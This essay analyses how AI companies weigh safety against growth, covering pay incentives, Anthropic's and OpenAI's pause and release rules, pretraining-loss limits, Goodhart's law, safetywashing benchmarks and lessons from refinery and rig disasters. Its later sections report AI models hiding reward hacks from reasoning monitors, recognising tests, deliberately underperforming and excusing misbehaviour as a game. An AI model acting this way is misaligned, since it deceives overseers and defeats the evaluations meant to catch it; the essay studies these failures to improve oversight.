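Multiplying the scores penalises a very low score more heavily than adding them does. The geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product, still rises in this example, from 64.0 to 66.5. Converting everything into money avoids arbitrary point scores, but the answer then depends on the estimated cost of a catastrophe, and two careful directors' estimates might differ by a factor of ten.

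A gate is a condition that a company must meet before it takes a step, regardless of its other results. If the gate were a safety score of at least 60, the company would pass in year one and fail in year two, however much it grew. Gates suit harms that money can't repair, which is why regulators don't let an airline make up for poor maintenance with punctual flights.

But a gate set at 60 gives no credit for raising safety from 61 to 95, and it fails a 59 and passes a 61 even when the test isn't precise enough to distinguish them. If the measured score has a standard error of 5 points, a company whose true score is 55 will pass about 16 percent of the time. A cautious board could require the low end of the margin of error to be above 60, and could then use weights or judgement to choose among the options that pass.

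### What pay rewards

Managers also respond to what the company pays them for. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model an employee divides effort between tasks, and the employer can pay only for results that it can measure. Suppose it can measure growth but not safety. The best bonus rate for growth is then

*b* = (*G* − *kS*) ÷ (1 + *R*)

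where *G* and *S* are the values of an extra hour spent on growth and on safety, *k* is the number of hours of safety work that each extra hour on growth displaces, and *R* is an allowance for the risk that a noisy measure adds to the employee's pay.

Suppose a manager on a fixed salary spends 25 hours a week on growth and 25 on safety. A growth bonus raises the time on growth to 33 hours and cuts the time on safety to 21, so each extra hour on growth takes half an hour from safety (*k* = 0.5). If an hour of safety work is worth twice as much as an hour of growth work, the best bonus is zero. If it is worth more than that, the bonus does harm even though growth improves. This result depends on the two tasks competing for the manager's time. If work on one also helped the other, *k* would be negative and the case for a bonus would be stronger.

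Holmström and Milgrom used the model to explain why many employers pay fixed salaries even when a bonus seems an obvious way to get more work. They gave the example of teachers, who may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking if their pay depends on test scores. They also showed that an employer can do better by giving easily measured tasks to some people and hard-to-measure tasks to others. This supports assigning an AI company's release reviews to people whose pay doesn't depend on sales.

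Paying employees in shares makes it harder to weigh safety against growth. Stock-based pay was nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's personnel costs in the third quarter of 2026, so even its safety researchers have a large financial stake in growth. The share price reflects safety only to the extent that investors expect accidents to cost the company money. The co-founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their equity weakens their incentive to favor growth, but growth would still give them more money to donate to causes they choose.

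It is unclear whether executives' bonuses at Anthropic or OpenAI depend on safety. The governance commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) include protection for staff who report breaches and a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its procedures, but none of them concerns pay. OpenAI is private, so it doesn't have to report each year on how it pays its executives.

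Microsoft has gone further on cybersecurity. In 2024 a US government review board called its security culture inadequate after a serious hack. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress that June that a third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's bonus would depend solely on cybersecurity. The company's directors assess their cybersecurity work, so executives can't earn that money just by improving a single metric.

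The amounts tied to security can still be small beside the value of an executive's shares. If an executive has $15 million in shares and a target bonus of $2 million, with 30 percent of the bonus based on individual performance and a third of that portion on security, then security determines $200,000. A 2 percent rise in the share price is worth $300,000. For the year to June 2024, the board roughly halved Satya Nadella's cash bonus, to $5.2 million, at his request because of the security failures, but his total pay rose 63 percent to $79.1 million.

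### Anthropic's commitment to pause

In early frontier safety policies, a developer named a dangerous capability and promised not to go further with a model that had it until certain safeguards were in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The policy's original version, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, stated that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

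Anthropic credits this gate with pushing staff to build the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and the company activated the required protections, called ASL-3, in May 2025. That same month, contractors' chats began to go unfiltered, an error the company took eleven months to correct. A company that checks whether a safeguard exists at launch therefore also needs to check later that it is still running everywhere.

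In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the commitment with version 3.0. It said the thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong claim that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous. Slower laboratory studies ended after more powerful models had appeared. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to build some safeguards for later models, and that governments had acted slowly. It cited "heightened competition" in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

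Its central argument is about collective action. If Anthropic stops for six months and an equally advanced rival doesn't, a dangerous model may still arrive on the same date, but from a developer with weaker safeguards. Anthropic would also lose some of its ability to do safety research. The argument is strong when rivals are close behind and less careful. But every developer that believes it is the most careful can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

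Under version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic still promises to delay models in some circumstances. Most of these promises concern "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if it comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress that AI plausibly caused.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Does it promise to delay? |
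| --- | --- | --- |
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
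| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

The table leaves out the most likely situation, in which a competitor is close and its safety measures are weak or unknown. If even one competitor fits that description, the promise in the second row doesn't apply, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

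Anthropic also revised the definition of the threshold in April and again in July. Under the July revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors keep the overall pace constant. The company says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which a constant pace would not indicate. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A trustee could reasonably accept the company's reason for the change and still insist that nobody revise the threshold while a model is close to it.

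Critics objected to the new rules and equally to Anthropic breaking the expectation that its policy was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, wrote in the personal post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise its policy but was responsible for the impression that it had given up that freedom. A commenter on the post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Mowshowitz reported that some observers now consider safety commitments from any AI lab worthless.

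Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause if it reached a threshold without adequate safeguards was weaker than many people thought. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, note that its escape clause at first covered only an "extreme emergency". From the second version of the policy, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They add that a burdensome commitment gives a company a reason not to admit that it has reached the threshold.

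They were rather negative about version 3 at first but became more positive, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep. They still think Anthropic could have promised more without its rivals' cooperation, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Amodei's defence, that the company needed flexibility, doesn't explain why it left out commitments as undemanding as these.

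In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) called for a slower pace but rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because of the danger that authoritarian states would build AI first. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he did not say what evidence would convince it.

### Who can stop a release

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, approve each Risk Report and make the final decision on whether its assessment is good enough to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks. So in ordinary cases, one of the two people who decide is also the person most responsible for growth.

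The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can demand further safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI committed to this in October 2025 in an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee's chair, who in 2025 was the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, can attend meetings of the for-profit company's board but can't be a member of it.

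The undertakings also require the directors of OpenAI's for-profit company to consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This duty is much stricter than the usual one for a PBC's directors, but someone still has to decide which questions are about safety. If managers treat the length of a test as a scheduling matter, profit may still influence it.

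In its April 2025 safety policy, which sets the thresholds that the committee can override, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that developer. Both companies can therefore relax their safety requirements under competition, but OpenAI has a committee that could still block a release.

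Outsiders can't easily tell how the committee uses its power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release. A published count of zero such interventions would be as ambiguous as a low rate of blocked actions. The public would learn more from a count of the conditions the committee had imposed and the days of delay they caused, and publishing those figures would reveal nothing about the models.

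### Limits based on pretraining loss

Later in 2026 the two companies discussed a gate that would apply to both. On November 22 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed "common limits" on AI development, based partly on how well models predict text. AI companies first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This stage is called pretraining, and the model's average error is its loss:

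loss = −average of ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 50 percent, its loss is 0.69 and its perplexity is 2.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 about 0.91. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. As loss fell from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical probability that a model gives the correct token rose from 37 percent to 47 percent.

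Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his suggestion that developers agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One such milestone would be a successor to today's method of monitoring the reasoning that models write down.

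The proposal has advantages. Developers already calculate loss, and it has kept tracking progress while many other tests became too easy. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called loss a natural measure to limit. Pachocki also acknowledged that publishing the figures gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, so the disclosure put his company at some disadvantage.

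Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published his company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining, especially from reinforcement learning, in which developers reward models for good answers. Developers can also change the figure by altering how they train or test a model. And a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

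His post compares loss with Anthropic's own index of capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz noticed that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's models had nearly the same loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A limit based on loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

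Companies' figures aren't comparable either, because each tests its models on its own code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total loss of 400. If one splits the page into 400 tokens and the other into 520, their average losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, so the second looks more advanced. Developers could fix this by using the same test text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens.

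In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could create such a shared test fairly easily. They worry more about an "overhang", a stock of improvements that researchers discover while the limit is in force but can't yet use in a large training run. If the limit ended or a company broke it, capabilities could jump. They also think today's pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training. Even so, they would support the limit if a reasonable third party enforced it, because a delay is useful and developers could add other limits afterwards. Pachocki didn't say who would enforce it.

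Jared Kaplan's alternative is to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, similarly wants to track how well people can monitor AI and how much of the work of building models AI does. Tracking several measures would catch models like o3, but it brings back Jensen's problem. If loss has passed its limit and the other measures haven't, a developer can argue either for stopping or for continuing. The companies could avoid that by agreeing to stop when any one measure passes its limit. They would then sometimes stop for no good reason, and they would probably find those false alarms the hardest part to accept.

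### What delays reveal

A company's choices show how it weighs safety against growth, whatever its policy says. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports Amodei's account of the best-known case. Anthropic had its Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a few partners building defences against such attacks had access. Amodei wrote that the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 could nearly match Mythos at exploiting security flaws, so the time the delay gave defenders was valuable but short.

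A director can turn a delay like this into a rough estimate. If a company gives up some profit to reduce a risk, then

value it places on avoiding the harm ≥ profit given up ÷ reduction in probability

Suppose a four-month delay costs $2 billion and cuts the chance of a disastrous cyberattack by 2 percentage points. If the company chooses to wait, it values avoiding the attack at $100 billion or more. If it then refuses to wait two more months, which would cost $1 billion and cut the chance by another 0.5 percentage points, it values avoiding the attack at less than $200 billion. Accepted delays set a lower limit on this value and rejected delays set an upper limit, so a director needs both to estimate it.

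The cost of delaying a release is hard to see in a company's accounts. Anthropic's revenue grew 144 percent in the second quarter, even though it held Mythos back for most of that time, but revenue might have grown even faster without the delay. A company could make the cost easier to check by recording its forecast of that cost when it decides to delay.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on November 30 that the company had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". The Rupture Brief noted that they named no outsider who had verified the pause. The pause is encouraging if it happened as described, but for now it is weaker evidence than the Mythos delay, because customers could see that they had no access to Mythos.

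Anthropic's newest promise would slow its progress much less. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes Amodei's commitment that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström finds this hopelessly inadequate, and arithmetic mostly supports him. Researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If the new one would make them 20 percent faster, it would let them do those 14 days of work in 11.7, so each wait sets them back 2.3 days. Over the six further generations that Häggström imagines, they would lose about two weeks. The promise does have a definite length and a clear test, which the Responsible Scaling Policy's provision for considering a pause lacks, and Amodei calls it an experiment and a first small step.

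Companies publicise the safety delays they are proud of but seldom mention the releases that went ahead over someone's objection. A fairer record would list every launch for which safety staff asked for more time, how much they asked for, how much they got and the expected cost of the delay. If they asked for 60 weeks in total over a year and got 15, the company would be giving safety much less weight than its most famous delay suggests.

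## How safety measures are gamed or mislead

If a company publishes how much extra testing time its safety staff request and how much they receive, its managers can improve the record by granting more time or by discouraging requests. For example, if staff request 60 weeks one year and 20 the next, and receive 15 each year, the share granted rises from a quarter to three-quarters with no increase in testing time.

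Managers who discourage requests in order to improve the figure are gaming the measure, because they know that what it stands for hasn't improved. But staff may also ask for less because they expect a refusal, and then the figure misleads readers without anyone intending it. A board should impose consequences on the people responsible for gaming, and find a better measure when the error is honest.

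Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company meant to mislead, but they can check whether its errors tend to make it look better. If each error were equally likely to help or hurt the company's image, five errors would all help it only one time in 32. Even that pattern doesn't prove dishonesty, because people check bad news more carefully than good news. A company's response to the errors it finds is better evidence of its honesty, and Anthropic's disclosure of the eleven-month gap in its biological safeguards counts in its favour.

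### Targets that replace aims

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse once governments use them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later generalised this into what most people now call Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

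| Variant | What goes wrong | Example | Sign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also chooses the luckiest error | A developer tests 20 versions of a model and reports the best result | The score drops on a retest |
| Extremal | The measure worked in the usual range but fails at the extreme | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit | The reading stays normal while other signs change |
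| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing the aim | A teacher raises students' grades | Related measures don't move |
| Adversarial | People with other aims respond to the measure | People breed cobras to collect a reward for dead ones | The figure improves soon after someone attaches a reward to it |

The regressional variant can occur without anyone behaving badly. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that chooses players by height alone. The players will be tall and probably better than average, but not as good as their height suggests. Suppose the 20 versions of the model are equally safe, with a true score of 80, and the test has a standard error of 3 points. The best of the 20 will score about 86 on average, but only about 80 when retested. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure, so a board should ask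 for a retest of whichever model the company selected.

Optimizing harder for a measure can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that which of these happens depends on how often the measure is very far from the truth. If its errors are always modest, a very high score still tends to go with a good result, but if a few errors are enormous, the highest scores come mostly from those errors, and selecting for them can make the true result worse. A safety test that is slightly wrong about every model is therefore less dangerous as a target than one that is right about most models and badly wrong about a few.

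In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gave Google's account of one of its own small training runs, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. No production model came from the run. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's full safety report.

| What Google measured | Change during training |
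| --- | --- |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the model didn't take fewer of them. A monitor that searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with their telltale features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have left about 11 of the original 100 and about 46 of the later 126 unmentioned, so the number of hidden shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled.

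Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could not affect the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions in the first run. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The case is a single small run, and Google inferred some of the hacking from features of the solutions, so the exact figures may not apply to other models. The more general warning is that a model's hacking can increase while its mentions of hacking fall, which only someone measuring both could notice.

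### Capability sold as safety

A developer can raise many of its safety scores just by building a more powerful model. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used that name for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety, and they tested which popular benchmarks allow it. Their method had three steps:

1. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning.
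2. They combined these scores into one capability score per model, using the combination on which the models differed most. It accounted for 71 percent of the variation.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety score, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means that they match, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one reverses the other.

They set every safety score so that higher meant safer.

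| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −0.67 |
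| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general capability, so a company could raise its scores on them by spending more on training, without any safety work. More capable models did worse on the tests for sycophancy and for usefulness to a weapon-maker. A company that reported only TruthfulQA could therefore show rising safety while its models became more dangerous in both respects.

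The formula used for a safety measure can matter as much as its subject. Two models whose stated confidence perfectly matches their accuracy can get very different Brier scores, a common measure of forecasts in which lower is better. A model that is right 95 percent of the time and states 95 percent confidence in each answer scores about 0.05, while one at 60 percent for both scores 0.24, entirely because it is less accurate. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, but only 0.20 between accuracy and a formula that isolates the error in the models' stated confidence.

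A high correlation means that the improvement would probably have come anyway, so a company shouldn't count it as a result of its safety spending. A director can ask whether the score also rose in models that received no safety work. The property can still be important, since people are better off with models that avoid misconceptions, whatever the reason.

The models in that study are now old, and later results are more mixed. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model judges whether a recorded session with an agent was unsafe. The headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge, but the share of harmless sessions that a model correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 with the first nine models.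 Claims about whether a benchmark measures capability therefore need to be tested on many models, and they may hold for one scoring method but not another.

Wang and colleagues also found that a monitor can do well on R-Judge without judging anything. Its headline score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe sessions that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. If a fraction *π* of sessions is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

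F1 = 2*π* ÷ (1 + *π*)

In R-Judge, 52.7 percent of sessions are unsafe, so a program that labels every session unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. That beats five of the 21 models with valid results, even though all five can tell safe sessions from unsafe ones to some degree. Evaluators can easily detect this flaw by calculating what a constant answer would score. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe sessions instead would give the program only 0.5.

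A model can also look safe because it is weak. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the highest safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It also had one of the lowest science scores in the group. The safety score doesn't count refusals, so an agent that tries and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Safety that comes from failed attempts would disappear once the developer built a more competent model.

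Safety is still separable from capability. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced agents' vulnerability substantially more than general improvement would predict. A company that wants credit for such training could publish results for the same model with and without it.

### The wrong hazard

An accurate measure that nobody has gamed can still mislead if it tracks a different danger from the one that matters most. Heavy industry learned this from accidents at companies that were proud of their low injury rates. Safety engineers distinguish personal safety, which concerns harm to individual workers from falls and similar accidents, from process safety, which concerns explosions and releases of hazardous material that can destroy a whole plant.

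On March 23, 2005, explosions and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board found that BP's leaders and the refinery's managers had concentrated on personal safety and put very little emphasis on preventing catastrophes, according to the board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary*. Carolyn Merritt, a former chair of the board, said in ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) that the focus on injuries gave a misleading indication of process safety.

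One instrument failed in much the same way on the day. According to the CSB report, the liquid in a tower stood at 158 feet at 1:04 p.m., while the control system showed the operators 7.9 feet. The liquid had risen far beyond the gauge's range, so the reading looked normal even though the level was extreme. People at the refinery did sense the danger, since its key risks for 2005 included "Texas City kills someone". When staff describe a hazard that doesn't appear in any of the company's figures, the board should doubt the figures first.

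Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, also tied pay to its safety figures. For 2009 it reported its lowest rate of recordable injuries ever, 0.77 per 200,000 hours worked, but four of its employees died in accidents on its rigs that year. Transocean withheld all executive bonuses for 2009, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in the National Wildlife Federation's *Gulf Spill Rig Owner*.

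On April 20, 2010, Transocean's Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and causing the largest offshore oil spill in US history. Transocean nevertheless described 2010 as the "best year in safety performance in our company's history". Insurance Journal's *Oil Rig Firm Transocean Awards Safety Bonuses Despite Gulf Tragedy* (2011) reports that the most senior managers got two-thirds of their possible safety bonus, which made up a quarter of their total cash bonuses. Barr (2011), in *Bonuses come first at Transocean*, noted that the statistics behind the company's claim left out the 11 deaths, nine of them among its own workers.

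The company measured safety mainly by total recordable injuries and a "Total Potential Severity Rate". Process Engineering's *BP 'slipped and tripped' to Macondo disaster* reports that the company gave itself zero for injuries after the disaster, but its score on potential severity still produced a bonus. As in any weighted scorecard, a good result on one measure offset a terrible result on another. In 2009 the company had in effect applied a gate by stopping all bonuses after four deaths. It didn't do the same a year later, and that inconsistency alone should have made its directors question the formula.

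Injury rates change very little after a disaster because they count every recordable injury equally. If Transocean's staff had worked 40 million hours (an invented figure), a rate of 0.77 would mean 154 injuries, and nine more deaths would raise the rate only to about 0.82. Disasters also have different causes from routine injuries, so the handrails and protective gear that prevent falls do nothing to stop gas entering a well.

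*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81 percent tested only risks that researchers had already defined, often with fixed prompts. Pass rates were the main or only result for 79 percent of the benchmarks, and only 36 distinguished levels of severity. Two models that each fail one question in a thousand have the same pass rate, even if one gave a user instructions for a biological weapon and the other insulted a user.

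Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how often people make that kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an old Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxicity. Because requests involving hate or toxicity are more common in real chats, the expected number of failures per million requests is about 11 for self-harm and 69 for hate, a sixfold difference despite similar refusal rates. The calculation leaves out severity, so a board would also have to estimate the harm from each failure.

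A director can check whether a company is watching the wrong hazard by asking staff to write down, step by step, how a catastrophe might unfold and which metric would change before each step. If no metric would change until people were hurt, the company isn't measuring the risk of that catastrophe.

### Silence taken for safety

According to EHS Today, company executives were on board the Deepwater Horizon the day it exploded, partly to congratulate the crew on having no lost-time incidents (injuries that keep someone off work). The absence of such injuries was very weak evidence that a blowout was unlikely.

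A company's count of safety problems can fall because staff report fewer of them. If 50 problems occur in a year and staff report 80 percent of them, the company records 40. If 60 occur the next year and staff report half, it records 30. The recorded count falls by a quarter even though the number of problems rises by a fifth. Staff may not report problems because they are afraid, because they believe reporting is useless, or because their manager's bonus depends on a low count. The CSB's report on Texas City criticised the lack of a reporting and learning culture there.

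Small problems usually go unreported first, because a death is hard to hide. A fall in minor reports with no fall in serious ones is therefore a warning sign of under-reporting. Transocean's 2009 figures fit that pattern, but they don't prove under-reporting, since minor and fatal accidents can have different causes.

A complete record can mislead too, if the event in question is rare. Suppose a catastrophe has the same chance, *p*, in every quarter, and that what happens in one quarter doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through eight quarters without one is (1 − *p*)^8. That chance is 5 percent when

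*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 31 percent

Eight quarters without a catastrophe rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only risks above about 31 percent a quarter. That figure is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true risk may be far lower. But a company whose risk was 8 percent a quarter would still have about an even chance of a clean record after two years. Lowering the limit to 1 percent a quarter would take 298 clean quarters, or almost 75 years.

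A clean record is some evidence of low risk. If a director at first thinks a quarterly risk of 1 percent and one of 10 percent are equally likely, eight clean quarters should shift the odds to about two to one in favour of the lower figure. But this calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, and AI companies replace their models several times in two years. A developer's record with weaker models is less informative about a stronger one.

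Near misses provide more data. Suppose a catastrophe requires three safeguards to fail. In one year the first fails 100 times, and in 10 of those cases the second fails too. If the third is about as reliable as the second, the company should expect roughly one catastrophe a year, even if it hasn't had one yet. The Los Angeles Times reported in *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) that both companies had near misses with lessons that could have helped at the Macondo well, where the Deepwater Horizon was drilling. BP investigated one event of a kind that can precede a blowout and discussed it informally with Transocean, but investigators found no sign that Transocean changed anything as a result.

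### Tests that models recognise

An AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently because of it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of runs when it takes a task for real work and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60 percent of the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 4 percent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 90 percent, the measured rate falls to 1 percent. The successor appears four times as safe, although both models misbehave 10 percent of the time in real work.

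A model could also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly on a test. Developers measure dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a deliberately poor result could lead them to release it with too little protection. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of whether the model could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

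Awareness of being tested can also distort results by making a model behave worse. In 2026, researchers who read models' reasoning saw some of them describe a scenario as a puzzle, a game or a simulation, and then use that as an excuse to misbehave. Such results may sometimes reflect only confusion, but a model that decides for itself when its actions don't count could make the same mistake in real work. A developer would therefore need evidence from real tasks before dismissing them.

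The obvious check is to search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested and compare runs with and without them. This works only if models write down what affects their behaviour. Google's accidental penalty trained a model to mention its hacks less often, and a similar penalty might train one to stop mentioning tests. Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is very good at this, better than any current model, but that nobody knew when Google released it because the relevant benchmark didn't exist yet.

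Behaviour in real use is a better check, but harder to obtain. A developer can compare how often agents cheat in its tests and on similar tasks in ordinary work. If the rate is 1 percent in tests and 5 percent in work, and reviewers searched equally hard in both, the developer should suspect that the model recognises the tests or that the tests are too easy. It can also build tests from records of real tasks, changing as little as possible, and see whether the cheating rate rises.

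### Moved baselines and withdrawn targets

The comparison a company chooses can be as misleading as a bad test. By Gray Swan's figures, Claude Opus 5.5 cheats 71 percent less often than its predecessor but five times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic could truthfully quote the first comparison, and a rival the second. A company that switches between such comparisons from year to year, quoting whichever is more favorable, has changed its baseline. The share of compute a company reports using for safety can mislead in a similar way, because it depends on which total the company divides by.

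A company can also choose the reporting period that makes its record look best. Suppose its incidents per million runs are 20, 12, 24 and 15 in the four quarters of one year, and 22, 14, 25 and 15 in the next. The company could announce a 40 percent fall between the last two quarters, although the average for the year rose from about 18 to 19. Comparisons that start at a peak are suspect, and so is a switch from quarterly to annual reporting in bad years.

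A company can also choose which test results to report. Wang and colleagues found that the same 18 models ranked differently on the three benchmarks that most of their models completed. A developer that ran five unrelated safety tests on an average model would have about a two-in-three chance of ranking in the top fifth on at least one. Readers who see only that result can't tell whether the model is unusually safe, so a company should list every test it ran before it reports any scores.

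A company can raise its success rate without achieving anything more by withdrawing goals it missed. If it has met six of ten goals, its success rate is 60 percent, and withdrawing two of the four it missed raises the rate to 75 percent. Anthropic explains the changes to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, so a reader can reconstruct the original list. But after the company retired its goal of systematically checking that Claude follows its constitution, Cheng noticed in November that the roadmap had no goal for alignment. There may be good reasons for that, but a count of the goals met wouldn't show that an alignment goal was missing.

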